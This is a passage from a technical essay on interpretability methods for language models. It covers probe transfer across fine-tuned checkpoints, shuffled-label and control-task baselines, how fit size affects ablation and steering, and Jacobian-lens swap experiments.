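transfer loss  =  [ S(A→A) + S(B→B) ] / 2  −  [ S(A→B) + S(B→A) ] / 2
```

An average like this can hide a failed fit. In the fourth row of the table, each bracket adds up to 1.45 and the loss is zero, even though B's own probe is almost useless. Reporting all four scores avoids the problem.

In Laubrock's authorship tests, the loss in d′ depended on which prompt positions the probe used. It averaged no more than 0.15 at any depth for positions within the text itself, but between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers at the last position, where the model is about to answer whether a human or an AI wrote the text. A loss of 1.9 would lower an AUROC of 0.98 to about 0.76.

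The small losses at the text positions are partly a ceiling effect. At those positions, 89% of the scores for textbook summaries and 67% of those for newspaper articles were already at their maximum. A fitted direction can shift somewhat without lowering such scores. The chats are a better test because the probes' scores on them had room to fall. The largest loss on the chats was 0.16.

Refitting the probes did not fully restore their scores at the last position. In four of the six families, a probe fitted and tested on the assistant scored 0.38 to 0.90 lower in d′ than one fitted and tested on the base model, for at least one kind of text. So the further training seems to have moved the information to other directions and made some of it harder to decode.

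In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The probes lost almost no performance. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out requests from the fitting dataset, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on requests from other sources.

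Yet the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe at an angle θ to that direction preserves a fraction cos θ of the distance between the two averages, or 82% at 35 degrees. The AUROC can fall by much less, because it depends on that distance relative to the spread of the requests along the probe's direction. A measured rotation is therefore poor evidence that a frozen probe has stopped working.

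The two studies used activations from different positions, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the request, with no question after it. These positions are closer to Laubrock's text positions than to the last position before an answer.

Successful transfer also doesn't establish what a probe measures, because a cue can persist through further training as easily as the property can. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests from the other sources.

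### Where a frozen probe fails

A frozen probe can fail under new conditions even when the information is still present. Jayabahu fitted probes on games in which the prompt states the secret bit, then applied them without refitting to games in which the model has to infer it. On one Gemma-2-9B model, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new games reached 1.000. The frozen probes' results alone would have suggested that the model no longer represented the bit.

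Using both frozen and refitted probes is safer, but the gap between their scores has no simple meaning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks and reports that the score of a probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of refitted probes fell only to 0.792.

A refitted probe can score lower because information was lost or because the property now takes more examples to learn. Attributing the refitted probes' fall of 0.072 to lost information and the other 0.078 to a change of direction could therefore count information that remains in the activations as lost. Refitting at several fit sizes can test this, since a gap that closes with more examples does not reflect lost information.

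*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checks that a frozen probe generalises within the original model before applying it to fine-tuned checkpoints. This catches probes that never worked, but it is not enough by itself. In Jayabahu's most extreme case, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials but disagreed on rival trials.

Researchers can't reuse a frozen probe across models with unrelated activation spaces. The activations often differ in length, so the probe's weights don't fit. Even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one model's activation has no connection to the 500th in the other's. A direction from one model is then effectively random in the other, and in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the useful one is typically about 0.016. The probe would score close to chance however well the second model represented the property.

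A researcher could fit a map from one space to the other and pass the probe through it, but the result would depend on the map's fitting corpus, as it does with a fitted lens. For unrelated models, refitting on matched samples is simpler.

### Shuffled labels

Controls for probes need the same number of fitting examples as the comparison they support, because that number affects what a probe can memorise. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning and the choice of layer. The test AUROC should then average 0.5. Laubrock shuffled the labels within each group of texts derived from the same original and got an average of 0.50.

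If a probe fitted on shuffled labels scores above chance on the test set, that is a sign of leakage between the fitting and test sets. To detect this leakage, researchers have to give all the rows from one document the same shuffled label. If some of those rows end up in the fitting set and others in the test set, the probe can use features specific to the document to predict their shared label. Shuffling row by row would hide the leakage because rows from the same document could get different labels.

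The shuffled control also shows how much choosing the best layer on the test set inflates AUROC. With 75 positive and 75 negative test items, the AUROC of a worthless probe varies by about 0.05 around chance (0.5). If 32 layers were independent, the best would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, and researchers can estimate it by repeating the layer selection with shuffled labels.

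The shuffled-label control does not detect whether a probe relies on superficial cues. A probe that uses only a text's format will score 0.5 with shuffled labels but will still do very well with the real ones. The control also does not reveal a shortage of examples, since the expected score with shuffled labels is 0.5 however many examples are used to fit the probe.

A partial shuffle can test for a known cue that researchers could not balance. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) applies a related control to measurements of checkpoints from different training runs. Using fifteen measurements per checkpoint seemed to improve the matching of similar checkpoints by 16.1%. Truong then scrambled the measurements but kept their relationship to simpler quantities such as loss, and 30% of the scrambled versions did at least as well.

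In a probing study, the equivalent is to shuffle labels only among texts with the same format. If the format agrees with the label in 90% of balanced examples, a probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.90 after this shuffle from the format alone. A score of 0.93 with the original labels would then be only 0.03 higher. With complete aliasing, the shuffle changes no labels, so the control can't help.

### Control tasks and selectivity

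Shuffled labels give a probe nothing that it could learn and apply to new texts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted a task that a probe could learn only by memorising. They gave each distinct word one fixed random part-of-speech tag, as Voita and Titov later did. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

```
selectivity  =  accuracy on the real task  −  accuracy on the control task
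```

On the first context layer of ELMo, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have got much of its score by memorising words.

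Hewitt and Liang then compared layers with the linear probe. They included an untrained network as a baseline.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First context layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second context layer of ELMo | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, and the second leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both kinds of tag. This weakens the claim that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but it does not show that the second layer does. Voita and Titov's code lengths for the same task favour the first layer.

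Hewitt and Liang also tested whether limiting the fitting data makes probes more selective, by fitting them on 39,832, 4,000 and 400 sentences. For parts of speech, smaller fitting sets raised selectivity and reduced accuracy only slightly, since a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise thousands of words. When probes had the harder task of finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, smaller sets substantially reduced their accuracy on that task. So a small fitting set isn't a general remedy for memorisation, because it can also prevent the probe from learning the property.

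Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random tags, is not comparable across fitting sets of different sizes. A probe can't learn the random tag of a word that is missing from its fitting set. If 95% of the words in the test set also occur in a large fitting set, but only 70% occur in a small one, the highest possible control accuracy falls from about 95% to about 70%. Selectivity can therefore be many points higher with the small set, even though the model is the same.

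Researchers also disagree about what control accuracy measures. Hewitt and Liang attribute it to the probe, since no model could have learned random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. It gives the model the task through a prompt, and accuracy was 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones. Judged by selectivity, this was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations do identify words, so some of the accuracy on random tags comes from the model. Voita and Titov make the more practical objection that researchers have to tune a probe's settings to get high selectivity, whereas description length needs no such tuning.

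High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out cues such as format. Such cues predict the real labels but not random ones, so a probe that relies on them can be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

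### Refits on disjoint samples

Researchers can directly measure how much a probe varies between refits by fitting the same kind of probe on samples that share no documents, as the Cambridge group did with lenses on Ministral. If two refits on model A differ by 0.03 in AUROC, a gap of 0.03 between models A and B may be an accident of the sample. However, samples from one corpus contain the same cues and have the same shortage of examples, so the refits can agree closely on a misleading result. The refits also share a test set, which has to be large enough to show the difference.

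Claims about directions need this baseline even more than claims about scores do. In the simplified case with 896 weights and class averages two units apart, the expected cosine between two directions fitted on separate samples of *n* examples is

```
cosine  ≈  δ² / (δ² + 4d/n)
```

Two directions fitted to the same model on separate samples of 1,000 examples have a cosine similarity of about 0.53, which is an angle of 58 degrees. With 100,000 examples in each sample, the angle is about 8 degrees. A researcher who fitted one direction on each of two checkpoints, using separate samples of 1,000, could therefore find a large rotation even if the checkpoints were identical.

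Tsatsos reduced this error by calculating both directions from the same requests, so they shared much of the sampling noise. He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In the models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, the control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, so the rotation was not specific to how the models represent harmful requests.

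## Why might a causal claim need this check first?

A probe can show that a property is readable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations along a direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They estimate that direction from a fitting set, and a poor estimate can make an important property look irrelevant or make two identical models look different.

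### Readable information may go unused

If models used whatever a probe can read, models with better syntax probes should also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted three types of syntax probe to each model, always on the same parsed sentences. One type learns to predict how many steps apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. They measured the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. A model is right if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

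The best of the three types of probe score explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models (adjusted R² of 0.049, p = 0.12). Agarwal and colleagues also looked at the single link that decides which sentence in a pair is correct, such as the one between a subject and its verb. They compared whether the probe found that link with whether the model chose the correct sentence, and the two agreed in only 40–60% of cases.

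Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena had a significant relationship with any probe's score: anaphor agreement, which covers words such as "herself". Even that relationship may be a coincidence, because a control probe fitted to a task unrelated to syntax also correlated strongly with accuracy on one phenomenon.

The models in the study may still use syntactic information. The best probe's correlation was about 0.28, but with 32 models a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship could still exist. Errors in the fitted probes would make that relationship look weaker.

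Truong found a different gap between decoding information and using it. He briefly tripled the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) while training small transformers, then recorded how their loss responded. Measurements of a checkpoint's internals helped predict how its response differed from the average for its own training run, but they did not reliably help find a checkpoint from another run that would respond the same way. This is only indirect evidence about what networks use, because the researcher, rather than the network, tried to use the information.

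### Turning a direction into an intervention

A more direct test of use is to change the activation *h* while the model runs. If *v* is a fitted direction with a length of 1, there are three common interventions:

```
Steering:   h  ←  h + α·v
Ablation:   h  ←  h − (h·v)·v
Swap:       h  ←  h + (h′·v − h·v)·v
```

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction to the activation. Ablation removes the amount already there. A swap replaces that amount with the amount from another input, whose activation is *h′*. With a truth direction, for example, a researcher could replace a false statement's amount with a true statement's and test whether the model then classifies the false statement as true.

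In 2021, Elazar and colleagues published amnesic probing, a method that uses ablation. They fitted a linear probe, projected out its direction, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this to remove the property. They then measured how the model's behaviour changed. Removing many directions could harm a model whatever they represent, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. According to Truong's summary, they found that a probe's performance was not correlated with the property's importance to the task.

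### How much does an ablation remove?

The answer depends on how accurately the researcher estimated the direction. In a simplified case, each class of activations scatters around its true average with standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions, and the two averages are a distance δ apart. The researcher estimates the difference between them from *n* examples per class.

Each estimated average has a variance of σ²/*n* in every dimension. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the error in the difference has an expected squared length of 2σ²*d*/*n*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to the true difference. The fitted difference therefore has a squared length of about δ² + 2σ²*d*/*n*, of which only δ² comes from the true difference. If θ is the angle between the fitted and true directions, then

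```
cos²θ  ≈  δ² / (δ² + 2σ²d/n)
```

Ablating the fitted direction also removes a fraction cos²θ of the true separation. The true difference has a component δ·cos θ along the fitted direction, and subtracting that component reduces the separation along the true direction by δ·cos²θ.

The table shows results for 4,096 dimensions, with averages two standard deviations apart. The last column is for the best possible new probe, fitted with unlimited data after the ablation.

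| Examples per class | Share of the separation removed | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of the best new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Suppose two identical models rely on the property, and removing it completely would lower their accuracy on some task by 40 points. If the loss is proportional to the class separation removed, removing a direction fitted on 100 examples per class lowers one model's accuracy by about 2 points, while removing a direction fitted on 10,000 per class lowers the other's by about 33. A researcher could easily conclude that only the second model uses the property.

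Using the same number of fitting examples does not always solve this. When two models have the same separation and each fit uses 1,000 examples per class, ablation removes 69% of the separation in a model with 896 dimensions but only 20% in one with 8,192.

A high probe score doesn't guarantee a good direction. If the class averages are ten standard deviations apart, 20 examples per class are enough for an AUROC of 0.999 in 4,096 dimensions, but ablation along that probe's direction removes only 20% of the separation. A direction can classify well while capturing only part of the true difference between the classes, but it must capture nearly all of that difference for ablation to remove the separation.

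Testing an ablation on the data used to fit it hides any failure to remove the property. Projecting out the difference between the two classes' sample averages makes those averages identical, so any linear probe has the same average output for both classes in that data. The property seems to be gone, even if 95% of the true separation remains in new examples. Researchers therefore need to test the removal with a new probe on fresh data.

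Researchers can estimate cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the fitted and true directions, without knowing the true direction. In this simplified case, it is about equal to the cosine between two directions fitted on separate samples of the same size. If that cosine is 0.3, ablating either direction removes only about 30% of the separation. This check detects random error but not error caused by a cue that correlates with the label.

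Fitting a direction on too few examples also makes steering less precise. The direction from 100 examples per class moves an activation about 4.5 units in irrelevant directions for every unit along the true difference. With 10,000 examples, the unwanted movement is about 0.45 units. Increasing α compensates for a weak effect, but it increases both movements by the same factor.

### What changes with real activations

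Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The formula still holds approximately if the total variance, summed over all dimensions, replaces σ²*d*. Uneven variance can lower or raise the share removed. If ten of the 4,096 dimensions have 30 times the standard deviation of the rest, the share falls from 5% to 1.5% with 100 examples per class, and from 83% to 60% with 10,000. If only 100 dimensions vary appreciably, it rises to 67% with 100 examples per class and to more than 99% with 10,000.

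The error is also now concentrated in the directions in which activations vary most, and these may carry topic, format or other information that the model uses. Ablating the fitted direction can then change the model's behaviour because of this error. A control direction drawn uniformly at random from the whole space would be too weak a comparison, since it would mostly miss these high-variance directions. A better control is a direction fitted to the same activations with shuffled labels, which has an error of similar size and shape.

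The fitting method also matters. A probe that classifies well gives less weight to noisy features, so its direction differs from the line between the class averages. Suppose the class averages differ by the same amount on two features, but one feature has nine times the other's variance within each class. The best linear classifier gives the less noisy feature nine times as much weight. Projecting out the classifier's direction removes only 61% of the squared distance between the class averages, even with unlimited data.

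Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe tends to use features that are not part of the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the concept based on such a probe can leave some of it in place and destroy information that the model needs for its task. A larger fitting set from the same corpus would not fix this.

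### When an intervention changes behaviour

The claim that changing activations along a particular direction changes behaviour doesn't need a fit-size check, because the behaviour changed regardless of how the researcher obtained the direction. Random error in the direction usually weakens the property's effect, so finding an effect despite the error is, if anything, more impressive.

The causal claim needs controls. A random direction, or one fitted to shuffled labels, should have much less effect than the tested direction at the same strength, and the model should still perform normally on unrelated tasks. If the researcher tried many layers and strengths, the control directions should get the same number of tries.

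*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) includes such controls. It studies models that pass activations through the same layers several times. Removing the lens direction for a relevant word affected the models' answers, but removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer in any of the three models tested.

Passing these controls doesn't establish what the direction represents. If a "truth" direction might be relying on a cue such as length, the researcher can claim that the direction affects behaviour, but not yet that a representation of truth does.

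### When an intervention seems to have no effect

An ablation that removes only 5% of a property may leave a model's behaviour unchanged even if the model depends heavily on that property. A claim that a model does not use a property therefore needs evidence that the ablation removed most of it. Researchers can refit the ablated direction on larger samples and repeat the ablation until the refits agree closely and the effect levels off.

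Even an accurate direction can have no effect at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes swaps along Jacobian-lens directions in a prompt for the antonym of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens gave only formatting tokens for both words. From layer 21, later positions already held the necessary information from the word, so the swap had no effect.

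For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap never worked. The lens didn't rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23, which was too late for a change to matter. That failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the word, since the lens may have missed an earlier representation. Refitting the lens on more or different text would help test whether it did.

Copying an entire activation from another prompt is a useful positive control because it doesn't require a fitted direction. In the same study, copying the activation for "Japan" into a prompt about Russia changed the answer at layers up to 21. If a full copy changes behaviour at some layer but a swap along one direction doesn't, the information at that position matters, and the fitted direction may not capture it.

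A model may also restore what an ablation removes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that removing one direction during the second pass could have no effect because the next pass restored it, while removing ten did have an effect. In Qwen, which is not looped, 97% of answers stayed correct in the control, 72% when one relevant direction was removed, and 64% when ten were. Better estimates of a single direction would not have revealed the additional effect of removing ten.

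### When one model seems to be affected more

To compare an intervention's effects on two models, researchers need to know that it was equally thorough in both. Matching the fitting corpora and fit sizes helps, but a wider model may still have a less accurate direction. Researchers can do better by increasing each fit size until refits agree equally well in both models, then measuring how much separation each ablation removes from fresh examples.

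The same steering strength α can also be a much smaller change, relative to the activation, in one model than in another, for example if the first model's activations are ten times as long. Researchers can compare each model's full curve of effect against strength, along with the side effects at each strength.

The effect should also be repeatable before anyone compares it across models. Truong continued training from each checkpoint three times, with and without the change in weight decay, using the same sequence of training examples for both. The differences between checkpoints were much larger than the differences between repeats. The equivalent check for a fitted direction is to refit it on separate samples and repeat the intervention each time. If the effect on one model ranges from 2 to 12 points across refits, a gap of 5 points between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

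### Does success validate the direction?

Some researchers would say that a successful intervention makes most of these checks unnecessary. They would argue that if changing a direction produces exactly the behaviour expected from its supposed meaning, the direction must be close enough to the real one. Random errors might disrupt a model's answer, but they would be very unlikely to turn it into a particular correct answer to a different question.

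This is a good argument when the prediction is specific. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The prompt named neither spiders nor ants. When they swapped the Jacobian-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* treats such results as some of the strongest evidence in the paper.

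A specific success could still have other explanations. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting any intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the layers, which makes this explanation unlikely.

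A successful swap also doesn't show how much of the representation the direction captures. A direction at a wide angle to the true one can still change an answer if the intervention is strong enough. The review's author expects errors in lens directions to matter more for interventions than for reading words. He points out that ablation will remove only a fraction of a concept, and that stronger negative steering also adds more of the error. A successful swap can therefore validate the claim that a direction has an effect, but not a later claim that the property has no effect on another task or matters less in another model.

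The argument is weaker still if the researcher chose the direction because it changed the behaviour in question. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by learning a direction that makes swaps produce the outputs a hypothesis predicts. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) object that DAS finds structure even in untrained models, citing experiments that other researchers published in 2023 and 2024, in which DAS had substantial effects on randomly initialised models. Such an effect can be real, because an untrained network still passes information from its input to its output, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned an abstraction.

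Rozner and Shain propose fine-tuning a model on one deliberately wrong example and observing which other examples change. This method does not fit a direction. In one experiment, they trained models to replace a word ending in "-er" with its stem, such as "taller" with "tall". They then tested whether the change spread more to other comparatives than to nouns such as "teacher".

The AUC for separating the two kinds of word, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 in five trained models and from 0.51 to 0.54 in untrained versions. These results support the method as a check on whether structure comes from training. However, the method changes the model's weights and produces no direction for steering or ablation. Simple similarity between activations at the best layer was also more sensitive, with a higher AUC in every trained model, by between 0.001 and 0.17.

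### Interventions along Jacobian-lens directions

Gurnee and colleagues' experiments are a useful test of these distinctions because their directions come from a lens fitted on general text, rather than from the prompts on which they intervene. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, given by its row of W_U·J. To swap two words, they find the amounts of the two directions that best reproduce the activation, then exchange those amounts:

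```
h  ←  h + V·(swap(c) − c)
```

Here V holds the two directions and *c* the two amounts. The part of the activation outside the two directions doesn't change.

On 50 factual prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results support the claim that the directions affect the models' answers. They are weaker evidence that Haiku relies less on such intermediate steps, because its lens directions may be less accurate.

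In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the same swap, such as France for China, worked across questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Over 16 such question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were more common when the original activation contained little of the word's direction. The failed number swaps don't show whether the model calculates without these representations or the lens directions don't match the ones it uses, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that either is possible.

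A different null result is more convincing. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about the passage's language and its choice of a famous author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The first two changes show that the direction was accurate enough to affect some behaviour. However, continuing the text might need less of the signal, or use a part that the lens does not capture, so the result doesn't show that writing Spanish is independent of every representation of the language.

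Estimation error could also affect their comparison of what the lens captures with what it misses. They computed a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 lens directions, which accounted for about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

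The researchers conclude that the lens part carries most of the causal effect despite its small size. However, an average over a limited number of prompts contains random error, and most of that error would end up in the remainder, making it look larger and less effective for its size than it is. Refitting on more prompts would show whether the remainder's share shrinks. Random error is a less likely explanation for why the remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates fixed. That drop suggests that most of the remainder's effect passed through the lens directions.

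### Would the swaps work with a lens fitted on another corpus?

Gurnee and colleagues checked how fit size affects ablation by fitting lenses on between 1 and 1,000 prompts. With as few as 10 prompts, the Jacobian lens already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts improved it modestly. Neither restricting the fitting texts nor leaving out some token positions meaningfully improved the lens.

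These checks tested whether other fitting data would make a better lens. They didn't establish whether a swap gives the same result with, say, a lens fitted only on Chinese text. There appears to be no published test of this. *Sparse Readout Prism* showed that the words a lens gives depend on the corpus used to fit it, but leaves tests of causal effects to future work.

The most informative case to repeat would be the one where the model had to give the antonym of the Chinese word for "small". Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model's Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long". They took this as further evidence that the model computes in English.

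To repeat this test, a researcher would fit one lens on English text and another on the same amount of Chinese text, ideally translations of the same documents. Each lens would supply directions for the English words and their Chinese equivalents. The swaps would need to change the activation by the same amount. Fitting a second lens in each language would show how much the success rate varies between refits.

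| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| English and Chinese words work equally well with both lenses | The model uses a concept shared by both languages |
| English words work better with both lenses | The model's intermediate computation is closer to English |
| English words work better with the English lens, and Chinese words with the Chinese lens | The apparent language comes at least partly from the fitting corpus |

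The original swap would still be evidence that those particular directions affect the answer, whichever result occurred. Only the claim about language would change.

The swaps could still work even if the lenses' top words disagree, because a small change in direction can reverse a ranking. If the two lenses' directions for a word have a cosine of 0.9, ablating one still removes 81% of the separation along the other.

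For lenses that use many directions at once, the overlap between their subspaces plays the same role as cos²θ. Saini and colleagues found an overlap of 0.877 between image lenses fitted on 10 and 100 images, so projecting out one lens's directions would remove 87.7% of the other's subspace on average. The overlap was only 0.510 when they calculated derivatives for the next block of layers instead of the final output. A comparison of interventions therefore has to match both the output used to fit the lenses and the number of images or texts.
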